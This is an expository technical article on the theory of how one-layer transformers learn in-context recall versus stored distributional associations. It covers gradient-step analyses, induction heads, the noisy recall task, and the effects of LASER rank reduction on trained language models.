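# Prompt or Stored Pattern: What Theory Says One-Layer Transformers Learn First

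## The question and the models used to study it

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute these probabilities, until the probabilities fit a large body of text. After training, the weights stay fixed, and a prediction can draw on both the patterns stored in them and the contents of the prompt.

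*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) illustrates the difference with the prompt "John gave a book to". "To the" is so common in English that "the" is a reasonable guess from the last word alone. If Mary appears earlier in the text, "Mary" may be the better guess, but the model has to get the name from the prompt because statistics about the word "to" won't produce it.

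A model is doing in-context learning when it predicts from information in the prompt, with no change to its weights, and in-weights learning when it predicts from associations stored during training. The simplest kind of in-weights learning is what Chen and colleagues call a distributional association, a prediction that depends only on the last token, such as "the" after "to".

Large language models both use information in the prompt and recall patterns stored during training. Theorists want to know which of the two a model learns first under gradient descent, the standard training procedure. They also want to know how the mixture of training data determines that order and how a second stage of training affects it. Current language models are transformers, and full-sized ones stack dozens of attention layers, but most of the exact answers concern transformers with only one. Chen and colleagues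 found the full training dynamics of even a two-layer network too hard to analyze, and proved their main theorems for one layer.

### One attention layer and one feed-forward layer

Write the prompt as tokens $z_1,\dots,z_T$ from a vocabulary of $N$. The model first replaces each token $z_t$ with a vector $x_t$, its embedding. An attention layer and a feed-forward layer then work on these vectors, and in the version that Chen and colleagues analyse, their outputs simply add up:

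$$a_t=\frac{\exp(x_T^\top W_{QK}\,x_t)}{\sum_{s\le T}\exp(x_T^\top W_{QK}\,x_s)},\qquad \xi = W_U\sum_{t\le T}a_t\,W_V x_t \;+\; W_U W_F\,x_T$$

$$p_k=\frac{e^{\xi_k}}{\sum_j e^{\xi_j}},\qquad L=-\log p_y$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ scores each token of the prompt against the last one, and the softmax formula for $a_t$ turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Attention returns the weighted average of the prompt's vectors after $W_V$ has transformed them. The feed-forward layer, $W_F$, takes only the last token's vector. $W_U$ converts both results into one score per vocabulary item, the logit $\xi_k$, and a second softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

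The cross-entropy loss $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token $y$ that came next. It is zero when that probability is 1 and about 0.69 when it is one half. Gradient descent computes how the average loss changes with each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: $W\leftarrow W-\eta\nabla_W L$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

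The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is $p_k-1$ for the correct token and $p_k$ for every other token. Attention and the feed-forward layer both learn from this error. Once either of them has pushed the correct token's probability, $p_y$, close to one, the error is close to zero and both nearly stop learning. If one part learns the answer early, it can therefore delay the other or keep it from learning the answer at all. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) uses this effect as the basis for a theory of a race between memorising and copying.

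The formula simplifies a working transformer, where the feed-forward layer also receives the output of attention and applies a nonlinear function to it. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025), in *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*, include the attention output in the feed-forward layer's input but keep that layer linear. Nguyen and Reddy train a network with a three-layer feed-forward part after the attention layer. They reduce it to a sum of two independent logits for the derivation, then test the resulting predictions on the original network. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, leave the feed-forward layer out of their main analysis, so any association must be stored in the remaining matrices. The finding that feed-forward layers memorise and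 attention copies therefore depends partly on how theorists design their models.

### Why one layer is bad at recall

Interpretability researchers traced the ability to find "Mary" in a real sentence to a circuit of several attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Each head is one copy of the attention computation above. The theory mostly concerns a simpler rule, in-context recall, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Given "Anna gave a letter to Mary. John gave a book to", the rule yields "Mary", because "to" has occurred before and "Mary" came after it.

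The induction head, a circuit that normally spans two layers, performs in-context recall. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) describes how the layers divide the work. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies a transformed version of the earlier token's embedding into the current position. The position of "Mary" then records that "to" came before it. A head in the second layer matches the embedding of the final "to" against these records, attends to "Mary", and outputs it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports that language models acquire most of their in-context ability in one stretch of training, during which induction heads also form. Altering the architecture so that the heads formed at a different point shifted the gain in in-context ability to that point too.

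An ordinary one-layer model has no step that records on "Mary" which word came before it. Its score for "Mary" and its output from "Mary" depend only on that word and its position number. Attention from the final "to" can find the earlier "to", but it then retrieves "to" itself.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) formalized and proved this in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. Let $h$ be the number of attention heads, $m$ the embedding dimension and $p$ the number of bits of precision. A one-layer transformer that performs in-context recall on every prompt of length $n$ must have $hmp$ at least proportional to $n$, even with an alphabet of three symbols. A two-layer transformer can perform the task with a constant number of heads, a constant dimension and precision of order $\log n$, provided the alphabet has at most $n$ symbols.

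The proof uses a communication problem between two people. Alice holds $k$ bits, Bob holds the position of one of them, and Bob must name that bit after a single message from Alice. Alice has to send at least $k$ bits because she doesn't know which one Bob needs. To turn this into a recall task, Alice's bits go in every second place of a prompt. A question mark goes just before the bit Bob wants, zeros fill the other gaps, and the prompt ends with another question mark. In-context recall at the last position then returns Bob's bit. In a single layer, each term of the attention average depends on only one token, so Alice can sum the terms for her tokens and send Bob the rounded totals, and Bob can add his own terms and finish the computation. The length of Alice's message in bits is proportional to $hmp$, so $hmp$ cannot be much smaller than $k$.

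The bound does not rule out a wide one-layer model solving the task on short prompts. In practice, though, Bietti and colleagues had difficulty training one-layer models to solve it on their data, and succeeded with two-layer models.

### Two workarounds

Theorists who want recall in one layer supply the missing step by hand, adding the identity of the previous token to the input at every position. Chen and colleagues define the input as $x_t=E(z_t)+\tilde E(z_{t-1})$, where $E$ and $\tilde E$ are two sets of embeddings, all orthogonal to one another. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang use the same input and write down a matrix that solves the task, $W_{QK}=\sum_q\lambda_q E(q)\tilde E(q)^\top$, where the sum runs over the tokens $q$ that can trigger recall. If the prompt ends in $q$, a position scores $\lambda_q$ when its predecessor is also $q$, and zero otherwise. Under softmax, with one match in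 a prompt of 256 tokens, $\lambda_q=10$ is enough to put about 99 per cent of the attention on the right token.

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, stack the position, the current token and the previous token in separate blocks of one long vector. They concede that an induction head typically needs two layers, but defend including the previous token in the input by pointing to Mamba and RWKV, two alternatives to the standard transformer that feed information about previous tokens into the current state, and to transformers with added convolutions, which do something similar. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, a 2024 paper, treats the two-layer requirement as an engineering problem and looks for a small change to attention that would let a single layer act as an induction head.

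The other workaround suits tasks made of items and labels, such as pictures and their names. In the usual format, an item and its label are two successive tokens, and the model has to connect them. Nguyen and Reddy join the two into one token and leave the label part of the final token blank. A single attention layer can then match the final item against the earlier items and take the label from the matching token.

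Both devices leave out a step that a real transformer has to learn. Until it has learned the previous-token head, the second half of the induction head has nothing to match against. One-layer theory starts with the previous-token half already in place, so it probably understates how late in-context recall appears when a network has to learn both halves.

### Testing the two abilities apart

If training gives every item a fixed label and also shows that label in the prompt, a model can answer correctly either by reading the label from the prompt or by recalling it from its weights, and a falling loss does not show which it is doing. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, separated the two abilities with prompts that only one of them can solve. Their 12-layer transformer received eight image-label pairs, then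 a query image whose label it had to predict. The images came from Omniglot, which contains 20 drawings of each of 1,623 handwritten characters. In the standard experiments, each character class kept one label throughout training.

The test of in-context learning used two classes that were absent from training. Each prompt contained four drawings of each class, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random for every prompt, so stored labels could not help. The test compared only the model's scores for 0 and 1, so guessing succeeds half the time. The test of in-weights learning used familiar classes with their usual labels but left the query's class out of the eight drawing-label pairs, so the prompt did not contain the answer. Guessing on this test usually succeeds once in 1,600 tries.

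Later work keeps this design but changes the data. Nguyen and Reddy test their one-layer model on newly drawn items with a copy of the queried item in the prompt, and on known items without a copy. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, also tests the model on prompts that give a known class a different label from the one it had in training. A model that relies on the prompt should output the new label. In Musat and colleagues' data, only common tokens have a fixed partner to memorise, so a prompt made entirely of rare tokens tests in-context learning, and a common token whose pair is missing from the prompt tests in-weights learning.

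A low score on the in-weights test can mean either that the labels are missing from the weights or that the model fails to use them on an unfamiliar kind of prompt. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023), every training prompt contained the query's class, so test prompts without it were unlike any the model was trained on. Accuracy on training prompts was 100 per cent while the in-weights score rose very slowly.

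*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a strategy that neither test detects. A two-layer network ended up finding the query's stored label in the prompt, even beside the wrong image, and copying it. This works only if the label is both stored in the weights and present in the prompt. The test with new items misses the strategy because those items have no stored label, and the in-weights test misses it because the prompt leaves out the correct label.

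One added test includes the correct label in the prompt but places it beside the wrong image. The final network scored 98.7 per cent on this test, where chance is 50 per cent, although it barely beat chance on the in-weights test. Another new test swaps the labels of the two images in the prompt to show whether the network mainly copies the label beside the matching image or the label that agrees with the one stored in its weights.

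One-layer models can learn this hybrid too. Nguyen and Reddy use only two possible labels and put 100 pairs in each prompt, so the correct label is practically always present, and their in-weights test cannot distinguish the hybrid from pure memory.

### What the experiments of 2022 and 2023 found

Chan and colleagues reported most of the findings that the one-layer theories are meant to explain. In-context learning grew stronger when training prompts were "bursty", with the query's class appearing three times among the eight pairs. It also grew stronger when the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,600, and again when rotated and flipped images raised it to 12,800. In-weights learning weakened with each of these changes. No model kept both abilities as long as all classes were equally frequent.

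This changed when the researchers made a class's frequency proportional to $1/\text{rank}^{\alpha}$, a Zipf distribution. At $\alpha=1$, roughly the value for natural languages, the model used the prompt to do well on new classes and memory to do well on the ten most common ones. It did not memorise the rare classes at any $\alpha$. Recurrent networks of matched size, an older architecture without attention, performed at chance on the in-context test throughout.

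The 2022 runs that most favoured in-context learning had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked. Singh and colleagues ran the same settings for up to 50 million steps and watched the ability decline again while the training loss kept falling. They called this decline transience. It was surprising because copying from the prompt was enough to solve every training example. More classes slowed the decline. A Zipf exponent of 1 delayed both the peak and the decline, and an exponent of 2 prevented in-context learning from appearing. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, seemed to prevent the decline. The 2025 experiments with the extra tests later corrected part of this account. In a two-layer network, at least, the hybrid replaced in-context learning, with very little pure in-weights learning.

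Reddy reproduced the dependence on data in a much smaller network, with two attention layers of one head each and a classifier on top, and tracked how in-context accuracy changed during training. It rose slowly at first, then jumped when an induction head formed. During the slow phase, the network had learned only to pick one of the labels in the prompt at random. With 32 labels in all and eight in the prompt, this raises accuracy from about 3 to 12.5 per cent.

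The loss stays nearly flat until the classifier has learned something and then drops sharply, because the first attention layer's softmax is nested inside the second's, which is nested inside the classifier's. Reddy did not see in-context learning fade during training, but suggested that larger networks trained on finite data may lose it as they slowly memorise the data.

### What "first" can mean

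Researchers who report that a model learns one ability first may be measuring any of three things, and the measurements can disagree.

Chen and colleagues prove theorems about the gradient at the start of training. They set all trainable weights to zero, take one step on a recall task with noise, and compare how much each layer's logits change. This shows which layer receives the stronger training signal from the data, but the effect on accuracy also depends on each layer's learning rate and on every later step. Because $W_V$ starts at zero, attention outputs zero whatever the attention weights are, so $W_{QK}$ receives no gradient in that step.

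Accuracy during training is closer to the everyday sense of the word. Chen and colleagues also tracked Pythia-1B, a language model with public snapshots from throughout its training, on 100 sentences like "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to". From about step 10 to step 1,000, the model consistently produced "the". The correct name began to rise in the model's predictions after step 500, but the model came to prefer it only after step 2,000. This is good evidence for the order in a real model, though on a narrow set of sentences. Such curves should be read with care, because in Reddy's slow phase in-context accuracy rose before any induction head existed.

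The solution a model learns first may not be the one it has at the end of training. In the 2023 runs, in-context learning came first as measured by accuracy but later faded. Nguyen and Reddy obtain the same sequence in a one-layer model when they regularise attention more heavily than the feed-forward part. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang study a recall model trained to convergence, so their results need not conflict with a theorem about the first training step on a similar task.

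*Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses prediction error to analyse which strategy a model ends up using. It compares a memorising predictor, which uses only the query, with a copying predictor, which uses only the labels in the prompt. The memorising predictor's error keeps falling as examples of an input accumulate, while irrelevant labels in the prompt stop the copying predictor's error from falling below a certain level. If memorising is more accurate in the limit, it eventually replaces copying, however early copying appeared. This argument does not determine the outcome in the 2023 experiments, where both predictors could in principle be perfect.

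## Recalling a token under noise: what the first gradient steps teach

Chen and colleagues built a recall task that a model can solve fully only by using both its weights and its prompt. On this task, the first gradient step already favours the feed-forward layer. A 2024 workshop version, *How Truncating Weights Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, aimed to explain why deleting parts of a trained model's weights can improve its answers. Their revision, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, focuses mainly on how the layers divide the work and uses deletion to test that division.

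### The task

The vocabulary has $N$ ordinary tokens and one generic token $\tau$, which stands in for words like "the". One ordinary token, $q$, is the trigger throughout training. Each prompt has its own answer $\bar y$, drawn at random from the ordinary tokens. Whenever $q$ occurs in the prompt, the next token is $\bar y$ with probability $1-\alpha$ and $\tau$ with probability $\alpha$. After any other token, the next one comes from a fixed distribution. The prompt always ends in $q$, and the model has to predict what comes next under the same rule:

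$$P(y=\bar y)=1-\alpha,\qquad P(y=\tau)=\alpha .$$

Suppose $\alpha=0.5$ and the answer for one prompt is "m". Then "m" follows about half the triggers in that prompt, and $\tau$ follows the rest. In the next prompt the answer might be "r", but the generic token is still $\tau$.

The best prediction gives probability $\alpha$ to $\tau$ and $1-\alpha$ to the answer. The model can predict the probability of $\tau$ from the last token alone, because $\tau$ follows $q$ equally often in every prompt. This link between $q$ and $\tau$ is a distributional association. Predicting the answer requires in-context recall. Every ordinary token is equally likely to be the answer, so the weights can't store any useful information about which one it is.

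In their theoretical analysis, Chen and colleagues assume that all ordinary tokens are equally common. With $N=65$ and prompts of 256 tokens, the trigger occurs about four times per prompt, and the answer follows it about twice if $\alpha=0.5$. By chance, the answer never follows the trigger in roughly one prompt in seven, and even perfect recall fails on those prompts. *How Transformers Learn In-Context Recall Tasks* (2025) analyzes training to convergence on a variant of the task and excludes such prompts.

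### The first step from zero

The model is the one-layer network of the previous section, with the previous token's identity added to each input. $W_{QK}$, $W_V$ and $W_F$ all start at zero, so every logit is zero and each of the $N+1$ tokens has probability $1/(N+1)$. Gradient descent pushes the logit of token $k$ up by an amount proportional to the error

$$e_k=\mathbb 1\{y=k\}-\tfrac{1}{N+1},$$

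where $\mathbb 1\{y=k\}$ is 1 if $k$ is the token that came next and 0 otherwise. Write $u_k$ for the output vector of token $k$, $\bar x$ for the plain average of the prompt's input vectors, and $\mathbb E$ for the average over training examples. The three updates are then

$$\Delta W_F=\eta_f\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_k e_k\,u_k x_T^\top\Big],\qquad \Delta W_V=\eta_v\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_k e_k\,u_k \bar x^\top\Big],$$

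$$\Delta W_{QK}=\eta\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_k e_k\,\frac1T\sum_{t}\big(u_k^\top W_V x_t\big)\,x_T(x_t-\bar x)^\top\Big].$$

Every term of the last update contains $W_V$, which is zero, so the query-key matrix does not move.

The gradients of $W_F$ and $W_V$ contain the same errors and differ only in the input vector that multiplies those errors. The effect of a step on a new prompt is therefore the error times the inner product of the training input and the new input.

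The feed-forward layer reads the last token, which is always $q$, so that inner product is 1. (The previous token's embedding adds about $1/N$.) The average error is $\alpha-\frac{1}{N+1}$ for the generic token and $\frac{1-\alpha}{N}-\frac{1}{N+1}$ for each ordinary token. Subtracting the second from the first gives the margin, the amount by which the generic token's logit exceeds the others:

$$\Delta_{\text{ff}}\approx\eta_f\Big(\alpha-\frac{1-\alpha}{N}\Big)\approx\eta_f\,\alpha .$$

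Attention starts out uniform, so it reads the average of the whole prompt. That average has a weight of about $1/N$ on each of $N$ orthogonal directions, and the inner product of two such averages is $N\times 1/N^2=1/N$. The errors are unchanged, so the margin is

$$\Delta_{\text{attn}}\approx\eta_v\,\frac{\alpha}{N}.$$

The proof counts only the current-token half of each input vector. Including the previous-token half would roughly double attention's margin, but the margin would still shrink as $1/N$.

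With $N=65$ and $\alpha=0.5$, every token starts at a probability of about 1.5 per cent. The average error is $+0.485$ for the generic token and $-0.0075$ for each ordinary one. At a learning rate of 1, the first step gives the generic token a margin of about 0.49 from the feed-forward layer and 0.008 from attention. This raises its probability to only 2.5 per cent, but later steps keep raising it. Chen and colleagues approximate the rise in its logit at each later step as $\eta(\alpha-p_\tau)$, where $p_\tau$ is its current probability. By that rule, the generic token reaches about 37 per cent after ten steps and levels off at 50 per cent, where its margin is $\ln 65\approx4.2$.

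The feed-forward layer learns faster because it receives the same vector in every example, while attention receives a diluted mixture. Any other direct route from the last token to the output should have the same advantage, and later work on ordinary text supports this. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) analyses transformers with several attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Each token's own vector still reaches the output matrix through a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. After $s$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, the output matrix has learned which token tends to follow which, with a strength proportional to $s\eta$. The leading term of the value matrices grows as $(s\eta)^2$ and that of the query-key matrices as $(s\eta)^4$. When $s\eta$ is 0.01, $(s\eta)^2$ is $10^{-4}$ and $(s\eta)^4$ is $10^{-8}$.

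Chen and colleagues' calculation also requires orthogonal embeddings. Their experiments use 256 dimensions, which is enough for two sets of 66 orthogonal vectors, since these need only 132. A language model with tens of thousands of tokens and a few thousand dimensions can have only approximately orthogonal embeddings, so what it learns about one token partly carries over to others.

### Sample size and gradient noise

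Those margins are averages over unlimited data. A real step uses $m$ prompts, and the gradient varies with the sample. Theorem 1 bounds the variation. Writing $\ell=\ln\frac{2(N+1)}{\delta}$, with probability $1-\delta$,

$$\big|\Delta_{\text{ff}}-\eta_f\alpha\big|\le \eta_f\,O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{m}}\right),$$

$$\Big|\Delta_{\text{attn}}-\eta_v\frac{\hat\alpha}{N}\Big|\le \eta_v\,O\!\left(\sqrt{\Big(\frac1{TN}+\frac1{N^2}\Big)\frac{\ell}{m}}+\frac{\ell}{m}\right).$$

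Here $\hat\alpha$ is $\alpha$ with a small correction for generic tokens in the test prompt, and $O(\cdot)$ hides constant factors. The feed-forward signal does not shrink as $N$ grows, so a constant number of prompts is enough, up to a logarithmic factor. Attention's signal is only $\alpha/N$, so $m$ must be of order $N$, again up to a logarithmic factor, to bring the last term, $\ell/m$, below that signal.

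A learning rate $N$ times higher for $W_V$ would let attention's signal catch up in size, but it would also multiply the noise, so the bound guarantees a reliable result only with many more prompts. Chen and colleagues therefore identify gradient noise as a key reason why the two layers learn different things.

The theorem doesn't fully support that conclusion. It is an upper bound on the noise, so it shows that order $N$ prompts are enough for attention but not that fewer would fail. The order-$N$ figure also comes entirely from the term $\ell/m$, which allows for the worst possible prompt, a single token repeated throughout. The square-root term covers ordinary variation and requires only about $1+N/T$ prompts, up to constants and a logarithm. With $N=65$, $T=256$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the variances in the proof make the relative noise in an entry of $W_V$ only about 1.2 times that in the matching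 entry of $W_F$.

The $N$-fold difference in signal is the more robust part of the explanation, at least for plain gradient descent with one learning rate. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a difference in gradient size alone may matter less there.

### How attention comes to favour the answer

Theorem 2 starts after the feed-forward layer has learned to assign probability $\alpha$ to the generic token $\tau$. The prompt does not help predict whether $\tau$ or the answer comes next, so the average error on $\tau$ is zero for any prompt, and only errors on ordinary tokens still drive learning.

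The value matrix $W_V$ changes next. When token $k$ is the answer, it appears about $(2-\alpha)T/N$ times in the prompt, compared with $T/N$ times otherwise (about 5.9 and 3.9 in the worked case). Even a plain average of the prompt therefore gives weak evidence of the answer, and $W_V$ begins to map each ordinary token to itself, at a rate of order $1/N^2$, which lets the model copy whichever tokens it attends to.

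Once $W_V$ copies tokens, the model's output depends on which positions it attends to, so $W_{QK}$ receives a useful gradient. In examples where the next token is $k$, $k$ has followed the trigger $q$ unusually often, so the gradient raises the attention scores of positions just after $q$. The score rises slightly more when such a position holds an ordinary token, because of the examples in which that token is the answer. A generic token doesn't get this additional increase, because the feed-forward layer has already removed the error that copying it could reduce.

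After one step on $W_{QK}$, any position just after the trigger outscores any other by at least order $N^{-3}$. Among the positions after the trigger, an ordinary token outscores the generic one by at least order $N^{-4}$. For $N=65$, these margins are about 1/275,000 and 1/18,000,000, before constant factors and the learning rate. Differences this small hardly change the softmax, so the theorem shows which way attention first moves but not that it ever ends up on the answer.

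Chen and colleagues also found an earlier shift of attention away from the generic token, while its predicted probability is still below $\alpha$. At that stage $W_V$ has begun to raise the generic logit in response to every token in the prompt, but least in response to the generic token itself, which occurs less often in prompts than the others. Moving attention off the generic token therefore makes the model predict it slightly more. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect would reverse if the generic token were more frequent than the others. That makes it a doubtful explanation for real text, where "the" is far more common than most names.

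Theorem 2 assumes infinitely many samples and a feed-forward layer that holds the generic token's probability at exactly $\alpha$ while attention learns. It also requires $\alpha$ to be at most about 0.38, because above that value the first phase pushes the self-mapping entries of $W_V$ in the wrong direction. The main experiment uses $\alpha=0.5$, so the theorem does not cover it.

### The two-layer experiment

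Chen and colleagues ran the experiment on a full two-layer transformer that had to learn its own previous-token head. Both feed-forward layers were small nonlinear networks. The ordinary tokens were the 65 characters of a small Shakespeare text, which also supplied the character and pair frequencies. Each prompt had 256 tokens, and $\alpha$ was 0.5. Training used plain stochastic gradient descent with 512 prompts per step.

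Within about five steps, the network predicted the generic token with probability close to 1. In the simplified calculation, that probability rises to $\alpha$ and stops there unless the learning rate is above $1/(\alpha(1-\alpha))$, which is 4 here. In the real network, the probability overshot $\alpha$, then fell as the network slowly learned to recall the answer. It ended near 0.5, the generic token's rate in the training data.

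Chen and colleagues then deleted the second feed-forward layer from the trained network, without retraining, and tested it on data with no generic tokens. The network gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.98. This is strong evidence that, in this network, attention had learned recall almost perfectly and the second feed-forward layer was adding the generic token to the output. The second attention layer also put its weight on answers after the trigger and skipped generic tokens in the same position, which supports this interpretation.

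In another run, the network trained first on data without generic tokens, and its second attention layer learned to attend to every position after a trigger. With further training on noisy data, the layer learned to skip positions that held a generic token. For the first few steps of this noisy training, the network again predicted the generic token almost exclusively.

The architecture determines which feed-forward layer holds the association. When both layers were nonlinear, deleting the first made the network predict the generic token more. When the first was nonlinear and the second linear, deleting either helped, and deleting the first helped more. Chen and colleagues also trained networks of three to seven layers on a harder task, in which the model had to determine by counting which of two candidates followed the trigger less often. Deleting the last feed-forward layer improved accuracy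 at every depth.

### Without a feed-forward layer

A model with only attention must store the generic association somewhere else. For Theorem 3, Chen and colleagues assume that attention has already found the correct answer, which reduces the problem to a single matrix $W$ that takes this answer as input. The matrix must output the answer with probability $1-\alpha$ and the generic token with probability $\alpha$.

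They prove the result for two ordinary tokens, with orthogonal embeddings, zero initialisation, $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.4, and gradient flow (gradient descent in the limit of very small steps). Under these conditions $W$ always has the form

$$W=\beta_1\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}+\beta_2\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\-2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

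where the columns are the two inputs and the rows are the two ordinary outputs and the generic one. The first part tells the inputs apart. The second treats them alike and sets the level of the generic token.

At long training times $t$, $\beta_1$ grows like $\tfrac12\ln t$. The correct token's margin over the generic one, $\beta_1+3\beta_2$, settles at $\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, where the model assigns the generic token probability $\alpha$. To keep that margin steady as $\beta_1$ grows, $\beta_2$ must become negative, with its magnitude growing about a third as fast as $\beta_1$. The second part of $W$ remains weaker than the first, and its singular value approaches 58 per cent of the first part's.

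Deleting the weaker part of the matrix leaves the correct answer with a margin of $\beta_1$ over the generic token, whose probability then falls towards zero like $t^{-1/2}$. The stronger part alone therefore converges on the correct answer without being trained separately, whereas the full matrix keeps predicting the generic token as often as it appears in the training data, however long it is trained.

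With more ordinary tokens, the generic association still occupies one direction of the matrix, but $\alpha$ determines whether that direction is the weakest. If it isn't, deleting the weakest part removes something other than the generic association. In a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers, keeping 5 per cent of the rank of a matrix in the first layer's value computation improved recall only slightly, and keeping 1 per cent ruined it.

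### Rank reduction in trained language models

A singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each with a singular value that measures its size. Rank reduction keeps only the largest pieces. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, applied this to one matrix at a time in trained language models and called the method LASER, for layer-selective rank reduction. A LASER setting specifies the type of matrix, the layer and the fraction $\rho$ of the maximum rank to keep. The method needs no further training, but it requires a search for a good setting. Sharma and colleagues searched on 20 per cent of each dataset and tested on the rest. *Compress to Impress* (2025) later reduced the computation needed for the search by using gradients from 100 examples to choose the matrices.

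LASER raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, from 13.1 to 24.0 per cent on CounterFact, a set of factual questions. RoBERTa and Llama 2 gained only two points each. The large improvements came from reducing late feed-forward layers, and accuracy rose most on facts that were rare in the training data. On questions that only the reduced GPT-J got right, the original had often answered "the", "a" or "of". The reduced model was slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, with its perplexity rising from 4.8 to 5.0.

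Sharma and colleagues did not explain why the small pieces of late feed-forward matrices store bad answers. Chen and colleagues' account fits the bad answers that are generic words, since a feed-forward layer learns associations with such words early and deleting them allows other predictions. But the small pieces on their own also produced wrong answers of the right kind, and nothing in the noisy recall task corresponds to those.

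During training, Pythia-1B learned to predict "the" long before the correct name, which is the order the theory predicts. Three Pythia models were also tested on 30 prepositions and 40 sentences ending in one, and "the" became a top prediction after about ten steps. Chen and colleagues also applied LASER to Pythia-1B's feed-forward layers. On the sentences about Mary and John, at step 14,000, this raised the probability of the correct name from 2.3 to 12.3 times that of "the". For the prompt "Madrid is located in", the ratio of "Spain" to "the" rose from 0.16 to 11.3, as the probability of "Spain" rose from 0.079 to 0.300 and that of "the" fell from 0.499 to 0.027.

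These results are best cases, because Chen and colleagues searched for the best layer and fraction on each dataset. For the names, they kept 0.8 per cent of the rank of one matrix in layer 11 of 16. The full model continued "Madrid is located in" with "the north of Spain", so "the" isn't a mistake there. When the prompt also included "the country of", the model produced "Spain" without any deletion.

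Mary's name is in the prompt, so the model can get it by in-context learning, but "Spain" is not and has to come from the weights. Chen and colleagues count predicting "Spain" as reasoning from context because the model must combine "Madrid" with "located in", but by the definitions used here it is in-weights learning. In the Madrid example, the model learns an association with the last word before it learns a more complex stored association, so only the sentences with names are evidence of whether a model learns to use its weights or its prompt first.

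In their last test, Chen and colleagues evaluated three models from 2024 on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Each prompt contained one to eight worked examples. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after LASER.

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 → 66.1 | 72.2 → 74.4 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 82.7 → 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 → 46.1 | 50.0 → 50.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 56.0 → 53.8 |
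| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 → 73.6 | 74.7 → 75.6 | 78.5 → 77.7 | 79.7 → 77.0 |

All three models improved with one or two examples and got worse with four or the standard eight. Phi-3's ten-point gain with one example is the only large change, and several of the others are small enough to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that deletion may help by removing spurious associations. But if deletion made models better at using their prompts in general, the benefit should persist with more worked examples, and here it disappeared.

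## The same recall task trained to convergence

Chen and colleagues' theorems cover only a few steps of training, after which attention favours the answer only slightly. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang study training to convergence. On a close variant of the noisy recall task, they prove that a one-layer transformer can reach the lowest possible loss and that gradient descent converges to it at a known rate, as long as they fix most of the structure of the weights beforehand. A later version of their paper, retitled *How Transformers Learn In-Context Recall Tasks?*, extends the optimality result to softmax attention.

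### A prompt that always contains the answer

The vocabulary now has a set of triggers and a separate set of answers. Each prompt gets one trigger $q$ and one answer $\bar y$, both drawn uniformly. The rest of the prompt can follow any distribution that meets three conditions: $\bar y$ follows $q$ at least once, only $\bar y$ or the generic token $\tau$ follows a trigger, and $\tau$ appears only after $q$. The prompt ends in $q$, and the next token is $\tau$ with probability $\alpha$ and $\bar y$ otherwise. Without noise, $\alpha$ is zero and $\tau$ never appears.

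These conditions exclude the prompts in Chen and colleagues' task that never show the answer. They also mean that how often $\tau$ follows the trigger in a prompt need not reflect the noise level, since $\tau$ may follow most of the triggers and still be the next token only half the time. The condition on $\tau$ is unrealistic for ordinary text, where it would mean that "the" appears only after "to".

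### One number per trigger

The model again adds the previous token's identity to each input, but the proofs replace softmax with either linear attention, which uses the raw scores as weights, or ReLU attention, which first sets negative scores to zero. The weights do not have to sum to one in either case.

In the noiseless case, Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang set the feed-forward matrix to zero and $W_V$ to the identity, so attention passes on each vector unchanged. $W_U$ reads off the current token. The query-key matrix is the sum over triggers given earlier, $W_{QK}=\sum_k\lambda_k E(k)\tilde E(k)^\top$, and they train only its strengths $\lambda_k$.

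In a prompt that ends in $q$, only the positions just after an earlier $q$ get a nonzero score, $\lambda_q$, and they all hold the answer. If there are $C$ of them, the answer's logit is $\lambda_qC$ and the other $N-1$ logits are zero, so the loss is

$$L=\ln\!\big(1+(N-1)e^{-\lambda_q C}\big).$$

Since $C$ is at least 1, the loss approaches zero as $\lambda_q$ grows. With 60 tokens and one occurrence of the answer, the answer has a probability of 50 per cent at $\lambda_q=4.1$ and 99.7 per cent at $\lambda_q=10$.

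Softmax attention with the same fixed matrices cannot do this. The attention weights sum to one, so the answer's logit never exceeds 1 and the answer's probability never exceeds 4.4 per cent. Multiplying $W_V$ by a growing factor removes these limits.

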